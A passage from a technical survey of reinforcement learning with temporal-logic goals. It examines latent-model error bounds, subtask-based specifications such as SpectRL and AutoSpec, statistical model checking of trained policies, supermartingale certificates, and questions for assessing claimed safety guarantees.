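The same bound holds for the average bisimulation distance between a state and its latent version. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for every action, the same probabilities of moving into each class of bisimilar states. The distance measures how far two states are from being bisimilar, as the largest difference between their values for any property that a certain discounted logic can express. A user can therefore learn one latent model and check many discounted properties on it.

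With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the transition loss must be below about 0.0005 to keep the average error in value below 0.05.

Even then, the bound applies to the average error over the states the robot visits, while the satisfaction probability concerns the start state. In episodes of 200 steps, the start state makes up about one in 200 visited states, so its value could be wrong by up to 200 · D without violating the bound. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two observations that share a code, but that bound likewise divides by how often each observation occurs. In a continuous environment a single observation usually has probability 0, which makes the bound infinite.

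### Estimating the bound from samples

The user cannot compute L, because the true distributions are unknown. To estimate it directly, one would have to return to each visited state and sample the same action many times, which requires a generative model. Delgrange and colleagues instead compare each prediction with the single outcome that followed. After every step they record 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the observed next latent state, and they average these numbers over T steps. This average estimates an upper bound on L. To be within ε of that upper bound with probability at least 1 − δ, they require

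T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

The formula for the number of steps doesn't include the number of states. With the experimental settings ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, it gives about 33,400 steps. When γ = 0.99, however, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the value, and estimating the bound on the value to within 0.05 takes about 13 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent samples, and consecutive steps of one run are not independent. It is safer to take samples from separate runs or far apart in time.

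The larger difficulty is that the estimate stays high in a random environment even if the latent model is perfect. Suppose the robot in the two-room example always chooses "slow", which changes rooms with probability 0.5. A perfect model gives each outcome probability 0.5, so L = 0, but the recorded number is 0.5 at every step. The bound on the average error in value is then 49.5. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the latent model inflates the estimate. The bound would be useful only if the model predicted nearly every step with near certainty.

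### Five simulated environments

In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues tested their method on five standard problems. They checked how likely the latent policy is to fail before the end of an episode, for example by dropping the pole or not reaching the top of the hill. The table gives their results for γ = 0.99, and its fifth column shows the estimated loss multiplied by 99.

| Environment | Numbers per observation | Latent states | Estimated loss | Bound on average error in value | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
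|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cart with pole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| car in a valley | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| two-link arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| moon lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds give no information about the real failure probability. In the 2021 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues found similar losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. They describe the losses themselves as upper bounds on the difference in value, but their inequality supports this only for γ ≤ 0.5, where the factor γ/(1 − γ) is at most 1.

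The models may still be much better than the bounds suggest. The latent policies earned about as much reward as the original ones. The 2023 paper also compares the policy's total discounted reward in the real environment with the latent model's prediction. The two differ by 0.04 for the moon lander and by up to 4.3 for the pendulum, on a scale from −50 to 50. However, this comparison measures rewards and doesn't bound the failure probability. The method has trouble with policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for some robotics simulations.

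Discounting also makes the failure probabilities look smaller. A policy that always fails at step 500 has a discounted failure probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.007. The figure of 0.002 for the two-link arm therefore doesn't show that failure is rare, even in the latent model.

When the robot has to reach a goal, the true probability of "F goal" is at least its discounted value, so a lower bound on the discounted value is also a lower bound on the true probability. This bound may be low, since a robot that always reaches the goal at step 100 has a discounted value of 0.37. Raising γ to 0.9995 raises that value to 0.95, but it also raises the factor in the error bound to 1,999, and L would have to be below 0.000025 to keep the average error under 0.05.

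### Formulas without a deadline or discount

As γ approaches 1, the factor γ/(1 − γ) grows without limit, so the bound guarantees nothing unless L is 0. Suppose the robot always chooses "fast" and slips with probability 0.001, but its latent model omits the slip. The transition loss L is then at most 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the discounted probability of falling into the trap from one of the rooms is about 0.09, while the latent model gives 0. The bound allows an average error of 0.099, so the discounted guarantee is correct and fairly tight. Without a discount, the same latent model gives "always fast" probability 1 of satisfying "GF a and GF b" from either room, but the true probability is 0.

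Delgrange and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that their method can support LTL because model checkers reduce LTL formulas to reachability. The reduction is correct, but their guarantee covers only discounted reachability. In their conclusion, they limit the claim to general discounted properties.

The bounds also assume that the environment is ergodic. Roughly, whichever policy the robot follows, it must keep returning to every state it can reach under that policy. A trap without an exit violates this assumption. RL experiments satisfy it because the environment restarts after each episode, freeing the robot from the trap. But if we treat all episodes as one endless run, a robot that always chooses "fast" slips, restarts and visits both rooms again, so it satisfies "GF a and GF b" with probability 1 and the formula loses its intended meaning. Delgrange and colleagues avoid this by labelling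 the restart and asking what happens before it, but the end of each episode then acts as a deadline.

Another problem is that every state in the latent MDP can follow every other, if only with a tiny probability. This happens because the network calculates the probability of each bit with a function whose values, in exact arithmetic, lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore leave even the trap, and under every policy it visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. Rounding tiny probabilities down to 0 would restore the trap, but it could also delete a real slip. To decide which probabilities to round, the designer needs the transition graph or a valid p_min, as in a finite MDP.

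### Dividing the formula into subtasks

A long task is hard to learn from a reward at the end, because a robot that acts at random almost never completes it. Designers therefore often divide the task into steps and train a separate policy for each. The specification language SpectRL is built for this. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe it as a fragment of LTL with four constructs:

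- "achieve b" means reaching a state where b holds.
- "φ ensuring b" means satisfying φ while b holds in every state along the way.
- "φ1; φ2" means satisfying φ1 and then φ2.
- "φ1 or φ2" means satisfying at least one of them.

Every such specification corresponds to an abstract graph without cycles. Its vertices are regions of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task in which the robot must get from one region to the next without leaving a given safe set. The robot satisfies the specification if it completes every task along some path from the start to the final region.

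Suppose a path has five edges and each policy succeeds with probability at least 0.98. The robot then completes the path with probability at least

0.98^5 ≈ 0.90,

provided each 0.98 holds from every state in which the previous policy can end. The calculation doesn't need the outcomes of the steps to be independent, because the condition covers whatever happened before.

If there are several paths, a planner can find the best one by applying the Bellman equation to regions instead of states. This is the idea of abstract value iteration. The final region has value 1, and for every other region u,

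x(u) = max over edges from u to u' of p(u, u') · x(u'),

where p(u, u') is the lower bound on the edge's success probability. Three edges at 0.97 give 0.91 and two edges at 0.94 give 0.88, so the planner prefers the longer path. Its calculation needs no transition probabilities for individual states, since each p(u, u') summarises all the transitions inside one subtask.

Multiplying the success probabilities of subtasks works for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A robot that has to return to two rooms forever must complete infinitely many subtasks. If each succeeds with probability 0.98, the product is 0.13 after 100 subtasks and approaches 0 as the number grows. A positive guarantee over endlessly repeated identical subtasks requires each one to succeed with probability exactly 1. Test runs can't establish this, but a designer who knows the graph of possible transitions can sometimes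 prove it.

### Where one policy hands over to the next

Designers usually measure a policy's success rate from a sample of starting states, not from the worst one. Suppose one policy takes a robot into a middle room and a second takes it from there to the goal. Under the second policy, the robot gets stuck only if it starts in one corner, which covers 2 percent of the room's area, so tests from random positions in the room will show a success rate of about 0.98. But if the first policy always stops in that corner, perhaps because it is closest to the entrance, the robot never reaches the goal, even though multiplying the two success rates, 1 and 0.98, would give an estimate of 0.98.

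The designer could instead test the second policy from the states where the first one stops. Multiplying the first policy's success probability by the second's success probability from those states gives exactly the probability of completing both steps. But the measurement becomes invalid if the designer retrains the first policy or the agent reaches the middle room by another route. Reusing policies in new combinations, which is one of the main reasons to use subtasks, makes this more likely.

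In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) combine subtasks with latent models. The environment is a map of rooms, and the designer can run each room only in a simulator. For each room and exit, their method trains a latent policy to leave through that exit without entering a bad state. It trains the policy and the latent model together, so it doesn't need a separate step to imitate an existing network. A planner then chooses exits using the success probabilities from the latent models.

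Their model of the environment simplifies the handover between rooms by assuming that the robot's position on entering a room follows a distribution that depends only on the direction it came from, however it crossed the previous room. This assumption holds if the doors are narrow and nothing else carries over. A robot that arrives too fast, or with an obstacle close behind it, would violate the assumption unless the entry distribution accounts for these conditions.

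To reuse policies and their guarantees, they estimate how often the robot enters through each door when a planner chooses exits at random. A policy's average success rate under these frequencies can differ a good deal from its success rate under the final planner. Suppose the random planner brings the robot in from the left 90 percent of the time, where the policy succeeds with probability 0.99, and otherwise from the right, where it succeeds with probability 0.5. The average is 0.94, but a planner that always enters from the right gets only 0.5. A designer who knows the frequencies can bound the failure probability for each door. Here the average failure probability is 0.059 and one entry in ten is from the right, so the policy fails from the right with probability at most 0.59. The guarantee is weaker for rarer entries, as it is for rarer start states in a latent model.

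The discount also accumulates from room to room. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always crosses a room in 50 steps has a discounted success probability of about 0.61. For five such rooms, the product is about 0.08. This is still a valid lower bound on the probability of success, but a user who relied on it would reject a controller that always succeeds.

In the case study, the robot had to cross a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, found no policy that reached the target, even with additional rewards to guide it. The combined controller succeeded with high probability, and the observed values were close to the planner's predictions. This is good evidence that subtasks make learning easier and that the latent models were accurate in this grid, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be for rooms where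 the handover depends on more than the direction.

### Bounds that hold from every state

No finite number of tests can cover every state of a continuous region. A designer who knows the dynamics can sometimes use a certificate instead. For a success probability of 0.98, this is a function V, never negative, with three properties:

- V is at most 1 everywhere in the starting region.
- V is at least 50 in every unsafe state.
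- Until the robot reaches the goal region or V reaches 50, each step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount above 0.

If a quantity starts at 1 or below, never becomes negative and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches 50 is at most 1/50. It also can't keep falling forever. The robot therefore reaches the goal region safely with probability at least 0.98 from every state in the starting region. If each policy's goal region lies inside the next policy's starting region, the five bounds can be multiplied without any further condition on the handover.

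A neural network can represent V, but someone has to verify that V decreases on average at every state, including states between the points that a program checks. This requires knowing the dynamics and the noise distribution, or bounds on both, which is about as much as a grid abstraction requires. Ambadkar and colleagues mention CLAPS, a 2023 method by Žikelić and others that builds neural policies for SpectRL tasks from reach-avoid policies with formal guarantees. They also mention work by Neary and others on verifying policies made of subtasks and on removing subtasks the robot can't complete.

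### Changing the specification to make it learnable

If the middle room contains a corner where the robot gets stuck, the designer can redefine the subtask so that the first policy must stop elsewhere. AutoSpec, a program by Ambadkar and colleagues, searches for such changes automatically. In their example, an environment with nine rooms has a trap state inside the intermediate region. AutoSpec compares the starting positions of successful and failed runs and excludes the trap from the region.

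The user supplies a specification, a learning algorithm and a threshold p. AutoSpec trains a policy for each edge of the abstract graph. If a policy succeeds with probability below p, it tries four changes in a fixed order and keeps the first that brings the edge above the threshold:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes areas where runs failed from the safe set.
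2. It adds a waypoint between the two regions.
3. It removes the part of the starting region from which runs failed. The preceding policy then has to stop in the remaining part.
4. It looks for another path to the target through regions that are already in the graph.

After a successful change, the learning algorithm trains the policies for the whole graph again.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the original one. Any lower bound on a policy's probability of satisfying the new specification therefore also holds for the original. However, a policy that is optimal for the new specification may not be optimal for the original. To remove unsafe areas, AutoSpec takes the last few states of the failed runs and cuts out their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the robot crashed on both sides of a doorway,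 this region may include the doorway. The new specification then forbids a route that a better policy could have used.

The threshold applies to each edge separately, so five edges that just pass at 0.9 guarantee a success probability of only 0.59 for the whole task. AutoSpec estimates each edge's success probability from runs, so an edge that is tested several times is more likely to pass by luck. Suppose the true probability is 0.88 after each of the four changes, the threshold is 0.9, and every test consists of 100 independent runs. Each change then passes with probability 0.23, and at least one of the four passes with probability 0.64. A designer who wants a guarantee has to test the final policies again on new runs.

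AutoSpec needs no transition probabilities. Its proof concerns only the two specifications, so it holds in any environment but doesn't show that the robot will satisfy either specification. In the experiments, AutoSpec helped existing algorithms learn tasks whose original specifications were too coarse for them.

### One neural agent for many formulas

The methods above train new policies for each task. Other work trains a single network to follow many formulas, including ones it wasn't trained on. LTL2Action, by Pashootan Vaezipoor and others (2021), is an early example. DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate (2025), also accepts formulas about infinite runs. Ambadkar and colleagues describe DeepLTL as combining automata with goal-conditioned RL, in which the network receives a description of the current goal along with its observation. The automaton determines what has to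 happen next, so the network can follow a new formula as a new sequence of goals, without further training.

The success rates that researchers report for such agents are measurements on the formulas, environments and run lengths they tested, not guarantees. An agent with an average success rate of 0.95 over 20 formulas may succeed 95 percent of the time on each, or always on 19 and never on the other, so someone who wants to use it for one formula needs the rate for that formula. Even a high average provides no bound for an untested formula, because the new sequence of goals may take the robot through states and handovers that never occurred in training.

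Formulas about infinite runs are even harder to test, because every test run ends. Researchers can count how often the robot visits its targets within, say, 1,000 steps. A slip probability of 0.000001 per step would hardly affect that count, but it reduces the probability that the robot keeps returning to both rooms forever to 0.

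## Checking a trained policy and reading a claimed guarantee

A user who receives a finished policy, perhaps a neural network, may only want to know how often it will succeed, which is easier than finding the best policy. With the policy fixed, each state has a single distribution over next states, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. If the user restarts the environment after every run and leaves the policy unchanged, the runs are independent samples. The user can count the successes without knowing the transition probabilities or how the network works.

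A learner has to choose among many policies. An MDP with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4^1000 deterministic memoryless policies, and runs of one policy give no information about states that only other policies visit.

### How many runs are enough

Researchers call this kind of testing statistical model checking. By Hoeffding's inequality, n runs are enough to estimate the success probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ if

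n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. Neither number depends on the size of the environment. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this independence to that of opinion polls, whose precision depends on the size of the sample, not the population.

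The calculation is simpler if the policy never fails during the test. A policy that fails in 0.1 percent of runs has a probability of 0.999^3000, or about 0.05, of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. So a user who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

Many testing programs use intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. The textbook interval discussed earlier puts the failure rate at exactly 0 when a test has no failures. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, this happens in 37 percent of tests with 1,000 runs. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that five of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method. Of the ten that can set the number of runs automatically, only two did so soundly.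 Most of the others stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, which can happen too early after a lucky streak.

As with AutoSpec's repeated tests, a supplier who tests ten policies and sells one that passes can't claim 95 percent confidence from that test. The supplier should either test the chosen policy again on new runs or divide the 5 percent risk of error by ten from the start, which takes about 5,300 runs per policy.

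### Runs end, but the formula may not

This method works directly for finitary formulas, such as "reach the goal within 50 steps". For other formulas, the tester has to stop each run at some step H, and the result may give only an upper bound or only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

For "F goal", the probability of success within H steps is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, because continuing the runs could only add successes. If 90 percent of 18,445 runs reach the goal within H steps, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.89 with 95 percent confidence, and the user doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. For "G not trap", the same test gives only an upper bound, because any run that is still safe after H steps may fail later. For "GF a", the test generally gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

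In the two-room example with slip probability p = 0.001, a robot that starts in room a and always chooses "fast" passes a test of 100 moves about 90 percent of the time. A test with 18,445 such runs therefore gives a precise estimate close to 0.90, although the satisfaction probability is 0. Runs of 10,000 moves would expose the problem, because almost none would pass. But with p = 0.000001, 99 percent of those longer runs would pass, and the tester cannot tell from the runs alone how long they need to be.

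### Recognising when a run has settled

In the product with the automaton, the closed set in which a run ends up determines whether the run satisfies the formula. The tester therefore needs to recognise when a run has entered this set, and Daca and colleagues use p_min to detect this.

Their algorithm builds a graph of the transitions that have occurred in the current run. It looks for a candidate, a set of states that the run has entered and moved among ever since. If the candidate has an exit, at least one of its states has a transition out of the set with probability p_min or more. A run that visits every state of the candidate k times without leaving has missed this exit k times. The probability of this is at most (1 − p_min)^k, which is below 1 percent for p_min = 0.01 and k = 500.

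A run may pass through several candidates before it settles, and a mistake about any of them would give a wrong verdict. For the i-th candidate, the algorithm therefore requires enough visits to bring the bound down to δ/2^i, so the risks add up to at most δ. It then uses a Rabin automaton to check whether the set is accepting. The expected share of runs it accepts is within δ of the true satisfaction probability.

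In the two-room example with p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first candidate under "always fast" consists of the two rooms. The algorithm accepts the run only after 5,296 visits to each room, which takes more than 10,000 moves, and the robot almost certainly slips before then. The trap then becomes the second candidate, and the algorithm rejects the run after 5,989 steps there. Under "always slow", the robot stays in the rooms, and the algorithm accepts the run after roughly 12,000 moves. The test therefore correctly gives close to 0 for "always fast" and 1 for "always slow".

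Daca and colleagues built the method into PRISM and used it to decide whether the probability of reaching a goal is above or below a threshold. The table compares its running time with that of PRISM's usual numerical calculation.

| Model | States | p_min | Testing runs | Numerical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth, 7 | 569,000 | 0.0078 | 3.8 s | 261 s |
| eql, 20 and 20 | 1,719 trillion | 0.5 | 31 s | timed out |
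| Herman, 21 | 10 billion | 0.00000047 | 570 s | 1.4 s |
| artificial chain | 39 | 0.5 | timed out | 2.0 s |

In the first two models every closed set is a single state, which the test can detect quickly. The Herman model takes longer because its small p_min requires many more visits. The artificial chain has only 39 states, but its runs can go through many false candidates before they settle.

Daca and colleagues write that for formulas without a deadline, "some information about the Markov chain is necessary" to give a statistical guarantee. Earlier methods needed the transition graph, or p_min and the number of states. Others needed the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, which is related to how quickly the chain settles and is as hard to compute as the satisfaction probability. Another option is the recurrence time of Perez and colleagues. The lower bound for "F goal" needs none of this,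 but it may be far too low if successful runs take longer than H steps. Fixing the policy removes the need to explore other actions, but the user still has to know something about rare transitions.

### Certificates for an infinite run

Counting visits doesn't work for a robot whose state consists of real numbers, because a run practically never returns to exactly the same state. The certificates mentioned earlier for subtasks avoid this problem. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced them for the goal of reaching a target without entering an unsafe region, with any success probability p below 1. The function V must be continuous and never negative, at most 1 in every starting state, and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state (50 for p = 0.98, as before). Outside the target, wherever V is at most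 1/(1 − p), each step must lower V on average by at least some fixed ε > 0. This makes V a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value, until the robot reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p).

For example, suppose a robot on a mountain path moves one metre per step, towards a shelter with probability 0.75 and away from it otherwise. It starts 3 metres from the shelter, and 10 metres from the shelter there is a cliff. If x is the distance to the shelter, we can choose

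V(x) = 2^(x − 3),

which is 1 at the start and 128 at the cliff. One step changes its expected value to

0.75 · V(x)/2 + 0.25 · 2V(x) = 0.875 · V(x).

V therefore falls on average everywhere outside the shelter, and the robot arrives safely with probability at least 1 − 1/128, or about 0.992. The true probability is about 0.9996. We only had to check one step from each position, yet the bound covers a run of any length. We also didn't need to know that the probability of moving towards the shelter is exactly 0.75, because the same V works as long as we know it is above 2/3.

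Žikelić and colleagues use neural networks for both the policy and V. Their method can train the two together, check an existing policy, or adjust one that fails the check. To verify that V falls on average throughout a continuous region, a program checks finitely many points with a safety margin. This is sufficient because a Lipschitz constant limits how much the expected change in V can differ between neighbouring points.

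The verification uses the dynamics f and the noise distribution, so the designer has to know both. If the program finds no valid V, the policy may still be good, but the user learns nothing about its success probability. The method also can't prove a probability of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe region, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

### From reach-avoid goals to LTL

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first such certificate for all LTL formulas. It uses a Streett automaton, which has pairs (A, B) of state sets and accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function W on a set of states that contains the start and that the robot never leaves. When the state is in A but not B, W must fall by at least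 some fixed ε per step on average. W must not rise on average when the state is in neither set, but it may rise when the state is in B.

We can think of W as a fuel gauge. Every visit to A uses fuel, and the robot can refuel only in B. Since W cannot fall below 0, a robot that keeps visiting A must keep returning to B with probability 1.

In the two-room example, suppose the robot starts in room a and always chooses "slow". To prove that it keeps returning to room b, let A contain all states and B only room b, and set W = 2 in room a and W = 0 in room b. After a step from room a, W is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so it falls by 1 on average. Swapping the rooms gives a second certificate, which proves that the robot keeps returning to room a. If the robot always chooses "fast", the set of states must include the trap, where W would have to fall forever without becoming negative. This is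 impossible, so no certificate exists, however small p is.

This certificate proves only that the formula holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach to probabilities below 1. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers complete certificates, which exist whenever the policy satisfies the formula.

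Finding W is hard in large systems because existing methods search for it by constrained optimisation. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that RL can supply it instead. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in room b, and γ = 0.9. Under "always slow", the expected discounted reward is 4.5 from room a and 5.5 from room b. Subtracting these values from the maximum, 1/(1 − γ) = 10, gives W = 5.5 in room a and 4.5 in room b. A step from room a lowers W by 0.5 on average, so W is a valid certificate. If the learned values are off by less than 0.25 in every state, W still falls on average and remains valid.

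The proof covers continuous state spaces, provided the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the average time to the next reward is bounded. But someone still has to check the resulting W, and that check requires the transition probabilities or bounds on them. Abate and colleagues tested the idea only on a finite grid world, where they computed the values from the known model instead of learning them from data.

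The published examples of certificates are still simple systems. Žikelić and colleagues solved three simulated control tasks. The examples for LTL formulas with probabilities below 1 are random walks, and that method requires polynomial dynamics. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) treats a pendulum controlled by a neural network. Its method trains the certificate from samples but verifies it symbolically, so the designer must supply the equations here too. These systems are much simpler than a robot that acts on camera images, for which nobody can write down the dynamics of the observations.

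### Six questions about a claimed guarantee

Suppose a supplier advertises a delivery robot as "guaranteed 99.9 percent collision-free", after 3,000 simulated one-hour trips without a collision. A buyer can examine this claim, or the claim in a research paper, by asking six questions:

1. Which formula does the guarantee cover? Here it is "no collision within one hour", which is finitary. A robot that collides in 0.1 percent of its hours gets through 1,000 hours with probability 0.37, and it is certain to collide eventually.
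2. What kind of guarantee is it? It could be an exact value, a PAC guarantee, convergence in the limit or a lower bound for one policy. The supplier has a lower bound with 95 percent confidence, which doesn't show whether another policy would be better. Some suppliers only search for a failing run, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. If the search finds nothing, the buyer has no bound at all.
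3. What does it assume that someone knows? The supplier's test assumes independent trips that are representative of real use. Other guarantees assume p_min, a recurrence time, a Lipschitz constant or the full dynamics. The buyer should ask how anyone could know this about the robot in question.
4. In which model does it hold? Here it holds in the simulator. For other methods it may be a grid, an interval MDP or a latent model, and the buyer then needs a reason to believe that the bound carries over to the real robot.
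5. Has anyone computed the bound? The supplier has. Many theorems prove only that some discount factor or some number of samples is sufficient, without giving a value that the user can calculate.
6. What happens if the environment changes? The supplier's test no longer applies if the robot moves to a busier street, or if an update changes the network.

The table applies these questions to two papers with "guarantees" in their titles: *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* and *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*.

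| Question | Hasanbeig and colleagues | Žikelić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| formula | any LTL formula | reach a target and avoid an unsafe region, without a deadline |
| kind of guarantee | convergence in the limit, from a theorem with a doubtful proof | lower bound p for the finished policy |
| assumed known | finitely many states, and the current state and labels | dynamics, noise distribution and Lipschitz constants |
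| model | a finite MDP | the equation that the designer supplies |
| bound computed? | no | yes, once a program has verified V |
| if the environment changes | the policy's success probability is unknown, as before | the bound lapses, but a program can check the same V against the new equation |

A user of the 2019 method can still test the finished policy to estimate its probability of satisfying the goal. But in two of the paper's three experiments, the robot has to keep returning to its targets forever, so counting successes in finite runs is not enough. Testing such a policy with the method of Daca and colleagues would require a lower bound on the transition probabilities, which the training neither requires nor provides.
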